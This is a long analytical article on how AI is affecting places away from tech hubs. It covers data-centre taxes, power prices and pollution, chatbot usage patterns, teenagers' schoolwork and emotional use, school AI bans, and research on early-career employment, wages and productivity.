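Once a data centre is built, the main benefit its county can expect is tax revenue. Brookings describes the traditional data centre as a warehouse-like project that brings a burst of construction work and then steady tax payments, with few other ties to the local economy. How much a county collects depends on the incentives its state and local governments gave to attract the project. Bahar and Wright found that state incentives equal only about 2% of construction investment in hyperscale counties, and that companies choose sites mainly for power, land and fibre-optic cables. If so, governments are probably giving up revenue for projects that would have come anyway.

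The evidence on whether data centres raise electricity prices is conflicting. Alvarez and colleagues found that prices rise in counties with more data centres, though only after some years. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) finds instead that doubling a state's data centre capacity lowered the average residential price by 3.5%, holding household demand fixed. That study compares where companies built data centres with the 1947 plan for the interstate highways, presumably because cables often follow highways and the 1947 planners could not have taken 2020 electricity prices into account.

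Both results could be right. A utility has to pay for its poles and wires however much power it sells, so a large new customer can reduce everyone else's share of that cost. Once spare capacity runs out, such a customer forces the utility to build new plant, and other customers may pay for part of it. The two studies also cover different areas and periods. *Data centers and local economies in the age of AI* uses data from 1995 to 2020, and the state study maps data centres built between 2015 and 2024. American electricity demand hardly grew for much of that time, so neither result is a safe guide to a period of very rapid construction.

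Pollution from powering data centres spreads beyond the counties that host them. Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, estimated that generating this power does about $25 billion of damage (range $10 billion to $33 billion) through air pollution and greenhouse gases, equal to about 5% of the industry's contribution to GDP. Texas and Virginia account for 30% of the damage. Planned expansion could raise the total by up to 85% in the near term.

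Yue and Zeng found that opposition is more common in places that already have data centres (*Why better‑off cities and towns see more benefits from data centers*, Athens County Independent). Residents may be reacting to noise, bills or broken promises they have experienced. But these places also get more proposals for new data centres, so residents have more occasions to object. The researchers add that some of the hostility may be about AI in general.

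### Do users elsewhere come out ahead?

The wealth from AI is concentrated in the hubs. Three quarters of American AI funding goes to one region, where a few thousand employees hold valuable shares. But tenants in San Francisco also pay some of the highest costs measured, while the average county with a data centre gains jobs. The pessimistic view that hubs keep the gains and send the costs elsewhere best fits rural counties that get few lasting jobs and pay more for housing, and perhaps for power.

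On a more hopeful reading, most of the benefit goes to people who use AI, wherever they live. *Data Centers* argues for judging these buildings by the work their computing makes possible elsewhere as well as by their on-site staff. Muller's preliminary comparison also supports this reading, since he found that the damage from AI's energy use was small relative to the potential productivity gains.

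The market value of the AI companies is consistent with this. To return a steady 5% a year to investors, a company worth $1.75 trillion would have to earn about $88 billion annually. The American economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year, so if AI raised output by 1%, the gain would be about $300 billion. This comparison only indicates scale, because Anthropic is one of several developers and sells abroad, but it shows that shareholders could become very rich while most of the value went to other people.

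The rents, share prices and pollution are already here, while the potential 1% is an assumption. Any gains would also not necessarily go to the people who are harmed. AI use is lower in rural counties, so a rural county that hosts a data centre has fewer users to benefit, and its residents could use the same chatbots if the data centre were in another state. Cheap AI may be a good reason for a country to want data centres, but it is no reason for a particular county to accept one. What the county gains depends on the jobs, taxes and electricity terms it can negotiate.

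## What has changed in daily life away from the hubs?

Most people who live far from an AI company meet the technology as a chatbot on a phone or laptop. The fullest record of how they use it is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), written by economists, most of whom work at OpenAI. They sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations on consumer accounts between May 2024 and June 2025. Software removed personal details and a language model sorted the messages by topic and purpose, so no researcher read them. The sample excludes company accounts and users who gave their age as under 18 or had opted out of sharing messages for training.

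The share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Work messages more than tripled over that year, but non-work messages grew eightfold, to 1.9 billion a day. New users don't explain the shift, because early users' messages also became less work-related. Some of the shift may come from people moving their work questions to employer accounts, which the sample doesn't cover. The share of work messages was still falling in December 2025, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026).

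Practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice, accounts for about 29% of messages. Writing and looking up information account for about 24% each. Tutoring alone accounts for 10.2%, compared with 4.2% for programming.

Looking things up grew from 14% to 24% of ChatGPT messages in a year, and Chatterji and colleagues regard it as a very close substitute for web search. A runner who asks ChatGPT for the Boston Marathon's qualifying times has mostly just swapped one search tool for another. Getting a training plan built around her age and injuries is a bigger change, because she would once have needed a coach or a lot of reading to get one.

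People also do more with ChatGPT the longer they have it. Six months after signing up, users send 50% more messages a day than at the start and have tried twice as many kinds of task, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). The number of tasks ever tried can only go up, so the rise in messages is better evidence. It is consistent with established users doing more while newcomers hold the average down.

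Programmers are overrepresented among Claude's users, but its use also follows household routines. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic found that personal conversations rise from about 35% of the total on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people ask for less help with slide decks and more with medical questions, investments and emotional support. Users ask for the news most often at 7 a.m. and for sleep advice at around 5 a.m. Recipe requests are 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average. On 14 April, the day before the American tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. These ratios show when people turn to Claude but not how many do, and the rise in recipe requests could start from a very low base.

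Neither company's records separate hub residents from everyone else, but that matters little for ChatGPT, which had 700 million weekly users in July 2025, about a tenth of the world's adults. Even if all of the Bay Area's roughly seven million residents had used it, they would have made up only 1% of the total.

### Schoolwork

Seven in ten American teenagers use AI for schoolwork, according to *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), a nationally representative survey of 1,017 people aged 13 to 17 by the non-profit Common Sense Media. The Bay Area has about 2% of the country's population, so even if every teenager there used AI, the rate elsewhere would still be about 69%. In 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, by the research organisation RAND, found a rate of 54% among middle and high school students. The age groups and questions differ, so the 16-point gap isn't a precise measure of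 a year's growth.

Among teenagers who use AI for schoolwork, 25% (roughly one in six of all teenagers) sometimes hand in an AI answer unchanged, 31% rewrite an answer to sound like themselves, and 35% correct or improve it using what they know. Many also use AI in ways that leave the work to them, such as checking a finished answer (43%) or getting feedback on their own draft (40%). Only 10% of all teenagers go to an AI tool first when they get stuck, while 65% try to work it out themselves or ask someone.

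Nearly 60% of teenagers surveyed by the Pew Research Center said students at their school used chatbots to cheat very or somewhat often, according to The New York Times' *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026). Pew did not ask them whether they had cheated this way themselves, and rumour can make cheating seem more common than it is.

It is much less clear whether all this changes what they learn. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a November review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford, found strong evidence of cause and effect in only 52 of the 1,686 papers in its collection. The collection had gained 868 papers since the previous edition, and 201 of them were randomised trials or close substitutes. A language model passed 97 of the 201 to human reviewers, who accepted 32. Most of the accepted studies of students took place in colleges, and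 only five of the new ones were in American schools.

The reviewers' main finding is that AI seems to help students more when they use it to understand something than when they use it to produce work, though neither reliably improves learning. American college students who studied unfamiliar material with a general chatbot did better on later tests taken without it. In one of these studies, students who mainly had AI draft their essays wrote better ones while they had access, but the advantage disappeared when they next wrote alone. The researchers did not assign students to a style of use, so those who had AI draft their essays may have differed from the start.

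An American study of an online maths platform comes closer to measuring the effects of students' ordinary chatbot use, outside experiments. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot in seconds, but a problem that depends on a graph is harder to enter. After ChatGPT came out, students began to spend less time on word problems than on graph problems. In supervised tests, where cheating is difficult, they also did worse on word problems relative to graph problems. General influences on maths teaching, such as the after-effects of the pandemic, should have affected both kinds of problem, so the difference suggests that chatbots were responsible. But the researchers inferred chatbot use from this pattern and did not observe it.

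Where students did gain, the follow-up tests came three days to a week later, so lasting improvement in education is still unproven. The wider literature does not settle the question. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reported on an audit of studies that pool earlier research on AI in education. All 39 favoured AI, but the auditors found serious flaws that peer review had missed.

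School districts have had to decide whether to allow AI in class without good evidence. On 2 September 2026 New York City banned student-facing AI in classes up to eighth grade, when pupils are about 14, and allowed high schools a short list of approved tools. Later that day Los Angeles announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI on district devices for all of its 378,000 students, according to Mills Rodrigo's *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (2026). New York's ban covers nearly 600,000 students, according to Klein's *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use* (2026). Together, the two measures cover almost a million children, or about 2% of those in American public schools.

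Both districts blocked ChatGPT within weeks of its release, then softened their position during 2023. This time they face organised pressure not to soften it. In March, New York proposed leaving most decisions to individual teachers, but dropped the plan after parents objected.

The restrictions will probably change lessons more than homework. Of the teenagers who use AI for schoolwork, 44% had run into a block on a school network or device, and 59% of those had switched to their own phone or laptop. An eleven-year-old in the Bronx is no longer allowed to write with a chatbot in class, but the ban does little to stop her from using one at home.

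AI use also differs by family income. Diliberti (2026), in *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More*, reported from national surveys of about 1,000 parents and 1,800 teenagers that higher-income parents use AI more and give their children more encouragement to use it. RAND regards this as a possible threat to poorer children's school results, but that follows only if the extra use helps. If much of it consists of getting finished answers, the richer children could learn less. The Stanford reviewers found little new evidence on which students benefit most.

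### Advice and companionship

Four out of five teenagers use chatbots "for schoolwork and emotional support", according to the summary of Chatterjee's *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support* (2026). This figure is hard to interpret because it combines the two uses, and schoolwork is much more common. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), based on 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, reports them separately, as shares of the 86% of children who use AI. The right-hand column below converts these to shares of all children.

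| Have ever used AI for | Children who use AI | All children aged 9–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Fun or entertainment | 89% | 77% |
| Schoolwork | 85% | 73% |
| Advice about their health or body | 57% | 49% |
| Decisions about their future | 49% | 42% |
| Practising conversations | 40% | 34% |
| Discussing feelings or personal problems | 37% | 32% |

About a third of American children have talked to an AI about their feelings, including those who have done so only once. The survey does give frequencies for health questions, and only 18% of the children who use AI ask it one at least once a week. When asked where they would go first with a question about their health or body, 73% of all children chose an adult and 12% chose a chatbot. Among children who use AI every day, 27% chose a chatbot.

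For adults, there are data on the share of messages about relationships and personal reflection, but not on the share of people who send them. Chatterji and colleagues found that these topics made up 1.9% of ChatGPT messages, which they called fairly small. Another researcher had earlier ranked therapy and companionship as the most common use of chatbots, based on posts from Reddit, Quora and online articles. People who post about their chatbot are probably more likely to have an unusual relationship with it, so the message share is the better guide to how common this use is.

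The 1.9% share of ChatGPT messages that are personal is a poor guide to how many people send them. Users sent about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or 26 each, which works out to about half a personal message per user per week. That average could mean that one user in ten sent five such messages a week, or that one in a hundred sent fifty. People in the first group might be talking over a quarrel with a sister, while those in the second may be relying on the program heavily. The figure also excludes apps that companies sell specifically as companions.

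The evidence of benefit comes from tools built to support well-being and tested mostly on college students. Walker and colleagues report some gains in resilience, social connection and confidence with other people, but no effect on measures of depression, anxiety and stress. Even the gains are weak evidence of how a general chatbot affects a thirteen-year-old who confides in it.

Evidence of harm is mostly correlational. Among children who use AI daily, 54% feel lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who use it less than once a month or never. Common Sense Media notes that lonely children may turn to AI for support, or that heavy use may crowd out healthier ways of coping. A one-time survey can't show which explanation is right. A more direct sign of trouble is that 17% of children who use chatbots had seen something from one that they felt wasn't OK or wasn't meant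 for their age, and only a third of those told a trusted adult.

A quarter of the children who discuss their feelings with AI, or about 8% of all children, said it sometimes seems to understand them better than most people do. For this group, AI may have changed something important. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, to hand over information about chatbots that act as companions, according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched*.

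### People who never chose to use it

Some of the widest effects reach people through other people's use of AI. In the 2025 RAND survey, 53% of English, maths and science teachers used AI for teaching tasks, and their students had no say. Results for students are mixed. Teachers who received AI-drafted comments gave more and better feedback in the same time. But in one trial described in the Stanford review, giving teachers an AI support tool lowered their students' motivation and confidence. A teaching chatbot also reduced achievement among the students of weaker teachers. The review suggests that judging and adapting the output of such a tool takes some expertise.

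Search engines have put AI in front of people who weren't looking for it. Three quarters of American children have seen an AI-generated summary at the top of their search results, while two thirds have used a chatbot. The change to any one search is small, but a reader who takes the summary as fact may never see the page it came from. Only 35% of children know that AI can't tell true statements from false ones.

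Businesses also use AI to write messages to customers and to people who have never dealt with them. Anthropic says that automated customer service, including help with payments and billing, is common in the traffic from businesses that build Claude into their own software. Sales and outreach work, which includes drafting unsolicited emails, at least doubled its share of that traffic between November 2025 and February 2026. These figures cover only one company's traffic and don't show how many people received the messages. But among firms that told the Census Bureau they use AI, sales and marketing was the most common use, so any of their customers may have seen the results.

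There is evidence about how much synthetic media people make. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that pictures, audio and video account for 7.8% of ChatGPT messages. At the mid-2025 rate of 2.6 billion messages a day, that would be about 200 million a day, although the category also includes questions about photographs people already have. How widely the generated media spreads, and how many viewers believe it is real, depends on what people do with it outside ChatGPT.

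Checking whether a video is fake can take a viewer a few minutes. Ibrahima Sory Soumah, a basketball coach, told *Question of the Bay*, on the San Francisco radio station KALW, that he doesn't use AI but now questions everything he sees online. He spends a few extra minutes, perhaps five or more, making sure it isn't fake. He lives in a hub, but the same videos reach phones in Nebraska. His account doesn't show how common the habit is, but if half of American adults spent even one minute a day this way, it would take more than two million hours in total.

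Fraud and automated decisions can change a person's life far more, and they are much harder to count. Someone who loses her savings after a call from a cloned voice may never learn that it was cloned, so complaint counts can't reliably separate AI-assisted fraud from the older kind. A loan applicant whose lender used AI to review her documents sees only the decision, so she will answer no if a survey asks whether AI has affected her. Surveys of the public therefore understate these effects by an unknown amount.

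### What people say has changed

Frequent users report a lot of change when they describe their own experience rather than their expectations. In Anthropic's survey of Claude users, 86% said AI had made their work faster, 82% that it had widened what they could take on, and 69% that it had improved the quality. Two thirds said they learn more with it, and 27% said it saves them money on services they would otherwise have bought. The respondents were regular users, many of them programmers and only 12% of them women, so the results show that AI has changed working life for committed users but can't be generalized to the public.

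Faster work doesn't necessarily feel like an improvement. Kundhan Dasari, a healthcare consultant in his twenties who uses AI to draft emails and analyse data, told KALW that it will "make us work at a faster pace" and that no one will be able to slow down.

The sample of teenagers is more useful here because it represents all of them, including those with no interest in technology. Among those who use AI for schoolwork, 66% say it helps them understand the work, not just finish it sooner, and 51% say it makes them more successful students. But 39% feel they are missing out on learning, and 38% say they come up with fewer ideas of their own. Since 66% and 39% add up to more than 100%, some teenagers must hold both views, and both may well be true at different times.

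Most children who use AI say they could go without it for a month without much trouble. Only 20% said this would be somewhat or very hard, and nearly half said it would not be hard at all. Among daily users, 42% said it would be hard.

Chatterji and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of what generative AI is worth to American adults. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson used choice experiments to estimate that consumers gain at least $97 billion a year beyond what they pay, which for many users is nothing. That is about 0.3% of the size of the American economy and averages around $370 per adult, though only users receive the benefit. Use has grown a great deal since, so the benefit today is probably larger.

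### Trust in the city and the countryside

Rural Americans trust AI less than people in cities do, and fewer of them use it. Their distrust may be a reason they don't use it, or a result of not using it. Anthropic had the same difficulty interpreting a survey of its own users. Those who handed over more of their work to Claude were more likely to say that AI had made their skills more valuable, but the survey couldn't show whether delegating had convinced them or whether people already enthusiastic about AI delegate more. Rural residents who have never used a chatbot may know AI mainly through fake videos, automated phone lines and a proposed data centre, which give them little reason to trust it.

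Familiarity with AI doesn't guarantee trust in it, either. The parents and teachers who won the restrictions on AI in schools live in New York and Los Angeles, among people who use it. Teachers in the New York coalition want the ban to cover high schools too, partly because they worry about teenagers who treat chatbots as therapists.

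## Have jobs, pay and output changed, and where?

So far, AI has not measurably changed employment or pay for most workers. People in their early twenties who want office work are the most likely exception, but economists disagree about how much of their difficulty finding it comes from AI. Output per hour is growing faster than it did in the 2010s, but AI probably accounts for only a small part of that.

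Much of the research relies on exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Bookkeepers are highly exposed and roofers are hardly exposed, whether or not they use AI.

### Danish workers who use chatbots

Denmark has unusually direct evidence on people who use AI, because Statistics Denmark can link a person's survey answers to monthly records of earnings and hours. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) studied 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including accountants, journalists, teachers, office clerks and software developers. They invited 115,000 workers to each of two surveys, in late 2023 and late 2024. The second was answered by 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces, and the economists followed their records until December 2024, two years after ChatGPT came out.

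Chatbot users earned more than similar colleagues who didn't use one, by about 9% where the employer encouraged chatbot use and 4% where it didn't. But the gap existed before ChatGPT, so the economists used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how much each group's earnings changed. If a user's pay goes from 40,000 to 42,000 kroner a month and a non-user's from 37,000 to 38,850, both have risen 5%, and the estimated effect of the chatbot is zero.

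The estimated effects on earnings and recorded hours were close to zero, and precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2%. Daily chatbot users did no better, and neither did people who said they saved more than an hour a day. Similarly, 97.7% of users said chatbots had not affected their earnings.

Their work had changed more than their pay. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other tasks. At workplaces that promoted AI, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks because of it, such as checking its output. Users were also more likely to have moved to a new occupation, and the earnings of users who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. People often change occupation for better pay, though, so many of these workers would have had a large rise anyway.

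Early-career employment fell in several of the exposed occupations, as it did in the US, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't. About 43% of workplaces encouraged it, and Humlum and Vestergaard's estimates rule out that this lowered the early-career share of jobs there by more than 0.33 percentage points. Adoption could therefore explain at most 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33) of a total decline of about 0.6 points.

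This comparison can miss AI's effects on firms that don't use it. If a law firm without chatbots stops hiring juniors because it expects AI to do their work soon, its early-career share falls too, and the difference between adopters and non-adopters can shrink or disappear. The records also stop at the end of 2024, before AI agents could do much office work.

### Young Americans in exposed occupations

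The best-known evidence of harm comes from ADP, an American payroll company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and tracked employment by age within each group.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the other three groups rose by about 10%. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had also grown by 10%. This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

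Employers have cut back on junior workers mostly by hiring fewer of them, not by dismissing them. Young workers already in jobs exposed to AI were no more likely to leave than before. Layoff counts don't capture this drop in hiring.

Employment changes also vary with how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks to Claude from those where they mostly work with it. Young workers' employment fell where people mostly handed tasks over. Where they mostly worked with Claude, it was flat or rising, and workers in their forties gained slightly. The economists suggest that AI substitutes for textbook knowledge, which is most of what new graduates have, and complements what people learn on the job. They describe the evidence for this explanation as suggestive.

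Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% over the period, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so these changes do not amount to mass job loss. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57% of them were in the two exposed groups at the start. A 19% shortfall among the young workers in those groups is about 1% of all jobs in the sample.

### Interest rates, remote work and the pandemic

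The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and higher borrowing costs discourage hiring. Remote work could also hurt junior workers, who learn less when senior colleagues are at home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in each respect. The table shows the resulting gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, for workers aged 22 to 25.

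| Characteristic held constant | Gap in employment growth (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Amount of remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Controlling for sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the gap, but the sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected software and consulting firms. Controlling for education halves the gap, and controlling for all three characteristics makes it statistically indistinguishable from zero.

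The better estimate depends on why graduates did worse. If something other than AI hurt them, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, 9 points is nearer the truth. But if AI is best at the kind of knowledge that degrees teach, holding education constant removes part of AI's own effect, and 18 points is the better figure. The payroll data don't show which explanation is right.

Exposed occupations were also on an unusual path before ChatGPT. Their position relative to other jobs rose by about 13 points during the pandemic and has since fallen by about 30. By late 2022, a fall of about 13 points had reversed the pandemic gain. The remaining 17 points came afterwards and are difficult to explain as a return to normal.

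A bigger doubt is whether the payroll sample represents the country. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13.2 points in the ADP data but 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which is within the survey's margin of error. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial firms. They differ in education, health and public administration, where young people in exposed occupations do much better than others in the survey. A change in how the bureau weights its survey may explain part of this difference. Young people who once would have joined a bank or a consultancy may also now be working for hospitals and school districts. The 19% is therefore probably too high for the whole country, but its direction looks right.

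### Why national statistics look calm

The Budget Lab at Yale University tracks whether Americans are moving between occupations unusually fast. Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder and colleagues published the first results on 1 October 2025, as Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025) reported. They used a dissimilarity index, which adds up the size of the change in each occupation's share of employment and halves the total. If office workers fall from 40% to 35% of the workforce, carers rise from 20% to 25% and everyone else stays at 40%, the index is 5, meaning that 5% of workers would have had to switch occupations.

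Over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, the mix of occupations changed slightly faster than in the early years of computers and the internet, but the faster change had begun before ChatGPT. The proportions of workers in jobs highly, moderately and barely exposed to AI stayed steady, and exposure did not rise among the unemployed. The method behind these findings could miss a small effect that was just starting but would detect a large one, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*. An update on 14 October 2026 still found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

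The Yale and ADP findings are compatible. If the missing young workers amount to about 1% of jobs, and all of them went into less exposed occupations, the index would rise by only about one point over three and a half years. Ordinary changes in the economy could easily hide a rise that small.

The labour-market research group Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimate that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its 2005–19 trend would imply (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, to 31.9 million, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

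The 1.5 million depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued, and the researchers name interest rates and excessive hiring during the pandemic as other possible causes. The 700,000 is an actual fall, but it is measured from a point soon after that hiring spree. There were roughly 155 million payroll jobs in April 2023, and white-collar work has since fallen from about 21% of the total to about 20%. That is again a change of around one percentage point, so it doesn't conflict with Yale's findings either.

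Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined government survey data for June, July and August 2026 because they thought this might be the first summer with enough AI at work for an effect to show. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who said they wanted a job but weren't looking added nearly two points to the rate but did not change the conclusion. There was some link between higher unemployment and occupations that allow remote work.

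This is harder to reconcile with the payroll study, but some graduates may have taken other kinds of work. A graduate who hoped to be an analyst and now manages a café would be missing from the exposed jobs in ADP's records, but she would not be counted as unemployed. Government surveys also interview few recent graduates in any one month, so they could miss a modest rise in unemployment.

### Has pay changed?

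The payroll study found little difference in base salaries between exposed and other occupations at any age. Base salaries exclude bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in the highly paid jobs AI is most likely to affect. Employers rarely cut salaries, so a weak market for juniors would tend to reduce hiring before pay.

Edlich and Slok (2026), of the investment firm Apollo, reached the opposite result in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. They compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 by how much people use Claude for the work. Real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7% lower in the high-use occupations, but they found no effect on employment. They conclude that firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay.

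It is doubtful that AI caused the estimated decline, which was 24.3% for service workers and 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter, with no significant effect for top earners. If AI were responsible, the largest effects would probably be among programmers and analysts. Low-paid workers had unusually large pay rises when the economy reopened after the pandemic, so slower growth afterwards may only reflect the end of that period. The Danish records, which identify individual users, are better evidence on pay, though they cover a different country and stop a year earlier.

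### Output per hour

American labour productivity, or output per hour worked, rose by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to revised figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December. In that quarter it grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, or about 1.2% over three months, the fastest since 2020. Quarterly figures are volatile and are often revised. The preliminary estimate for the quarter was 3.6%, and the bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* had reported a rise of 2.1% over the year.

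Longer periods are more informative:

| Period | Average annual productivity growth |
|---|---|
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |

Output per hour has grown much faster since 2019 than in the decade before, at about the normal post-war rate. The extra 0.8 percentage points a year have compounded, so an hour of work now produces about 5% more than it would have at the earlier pace.

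Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, estimates that AI has contributed around half a percentage point in total since 2019, roughly a tenth of this improvement, as 冯 (2026) reported in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*. He expects AI to help lift annual growth from 1.5% to about 2.5%, well short of the 10% that some in Silicon Valley hope for.

Staff economists at the Federal Reserve agree that the effect is small so far. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) attributes the recent pickup to factors that predate the wide use of generative AI, though most of the analysis was finished in June, before the strong third quarter. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, is more sceptical than Furman. He told the same Chinese outlet in July that the productivity growth of 2024 and 2025 did not come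 from total factor productivity, the part of growth that isn't due to extra workers and equipment. He also said growth had slowed in 2026, but that was before the third-quarter figures came out.

Forecasts differ even more than estimates of the present. According to the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, Daron Acemoglu used the same formula in 2024 as Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel but reached a very different answer. The formula roughly multiplies the share of the economy's work that AI will affect by the average saving on that work. If AI affects 5% of work and saves 14% on it, productivity rises 0.7% over a decade. If it affects 20% and saves 30%, productivity rises 6%. Acemoglu's forecast was a gain of less than 0.07 percentage points a year. The economists disagree about how many tasks firms will find it worthwhile to hand to AI and how much they will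 save, and the productivity statistics can't yet show who is right.

AI can also raise output through companies' spending on it, because building a data centre counts toward GDP whether or not anyone gets useful work out of it. *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added...* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports an estimate by Apollo's Torsten Slok that AI investment added about 1.3 percentage points to recent US growth. Many of the chips in data centres are imported, and imports are subtracted when calculating GDP, so the net contribution is smaller if Slok did not subtract them.

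Workers' share of output fell to 52.7% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947, and real hourly pay rose by only 0.7% over the year. Both are what we would expect if AI were replacing labour, but the share was falling long before generative AI.

The productivity release has no figures for cities or states, but it shows that manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1% over the year, so the growth came from other sectors. Counties that depend on factories probably saw little of that growth.

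### Exposed work is mostly in cities

Industrial robots weld, paint and lift, so the earlier wave of automation hit places that made cars and metal goods, many of them smaller cities in the Midwest and South. Generative AI is best at writing, programming, analysis and record-keeping, which employers concentrate in large cities, where more graduates live. In the payroll study, graduates make up at most 35% of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth. A metro area with many lawyers and financial analysts is therefore more exposed to generative AI than a mill town, the opposite of the pattern with robots.

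Small towns have exposed jobs too. Nearly every county seat employs some bank tellers, office clerks, bookkeepers and receptionists, who all rank fairly high for exposure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that in occupations with few graduates, employment in exposed and less exposed jobs diverged for workers up to age 30, not just 25. They suggest that experience protects workers without degrees less than those with degrees. Women do more exposed work than men at every age, and employment has fallen more steeply for young women.

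The surveys and Claude records show that actual use is also uneven, so AI is not changing all the jobs it could. Yale's researchers found little correlation between exposure and Claude use across occupations. Lawyers and doctors are highly exposed, but liability and privacy rules slow their use of AI. Even heavy use needn't reduce employment. Radiologists' work seems well suited to AI, yet they are busier and better paid than ever, according to Brookings, because demand for scans has grown.

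### Regional differences among young workers

The payroll study, one of the few to compare places directly, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell in every region of the US between November 2022 and June 2026, but by very different amounts.

| Region | Change in employment, most exposed fifth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| West | −21% |
| Northeast | −13% |
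| Midwest | −9% |
| South | −7% |

The South's population and economy have been growing quickly, which would soften the fall there regardless of AI. But general growth is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because estimates comparing exposed with less exposed occupations within each region show a consistent pattern.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also grouped states by Claude use relative to the size of their labour force. Employment of the most exposed young workers fell by about 19% in the states with the heaviest use, and the decline was smallest in those with the lightest. This is consistent with AI use reducing junior hiring, but it is weak evidence of cause, because the states with heavy Claude use are those with many programmers, and technology firms were cutting back after the pandemic for several reasons. San Francisco, for instance, lost technology jobs while receiving heavy AI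 investment. Excluding technology firms barely changes the national result, but the economists did not report whether the differences between states also hold without those firms.

Regions are also too large to show whether the decline is confined to hubs. The West includes both Silicon Valley and rural Idaho. If employment fell by 45% in a hub with a quarter of the region's exposed young workers and by 13% everywhere else, the region's average decline would be the same 21%. The 7% fall in the South is more useful because no part of that region dominates AI development. It suggests the hiring slowdown extends well beyond the hubs, whatever its cause.

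Two government datasets add some support. A 2026 Census Bureau working paper by Tucker used administrative records to compare industries within states and found that early-career hiring fell in exposed industries soon after ChatGPT's release. After adjustment, some of the decline may have started before the release. In California, researchers using unemployment insurance claims found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates, an increase that doesn't appear in the national payroll sample.

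The mismatch between ADP and the American Community Survey may also be partly geographical. Young people in exposed occupations did better in health, education and public administration than in private offices. Employers in those three sectors exist almost everywhere, and in many smaller places they are the largest. A county whose biggest employer is a hospital could have escaped most of the slowdown, though nobody has tested this.

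### The internet and local wages

For wages, the closest precedent is the commercial internet, which spread quickly but seems to have raised pay in only a few places. *The Internet and Local Wages: A Puzzle* (Chris Forman, Avi Goldfarb and Shane Greenstein, 2012) compares wage growth across US counties between 1995 and 2000. By 2000, about nine in ten workplaces with more than 100 staff had basic internet access, such as email and web browsing, but only about one in eight used the internet for advanced purposes, such as online sales or purchasing.

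Wages grew faster in counties where businesses made more advanced use of the internet, but almost entirely in the roughly 6% of counties that were already doing well. Those counties had large populations, high incomes, many graduates and a concentration of industries that relied on computers. Advanced internet use accounted for more than half of the difference in wage growth between them and other counties. Elsewhere, it was associated with little or no extra wage growth, so it did little or nothing to help poorer places catch up.

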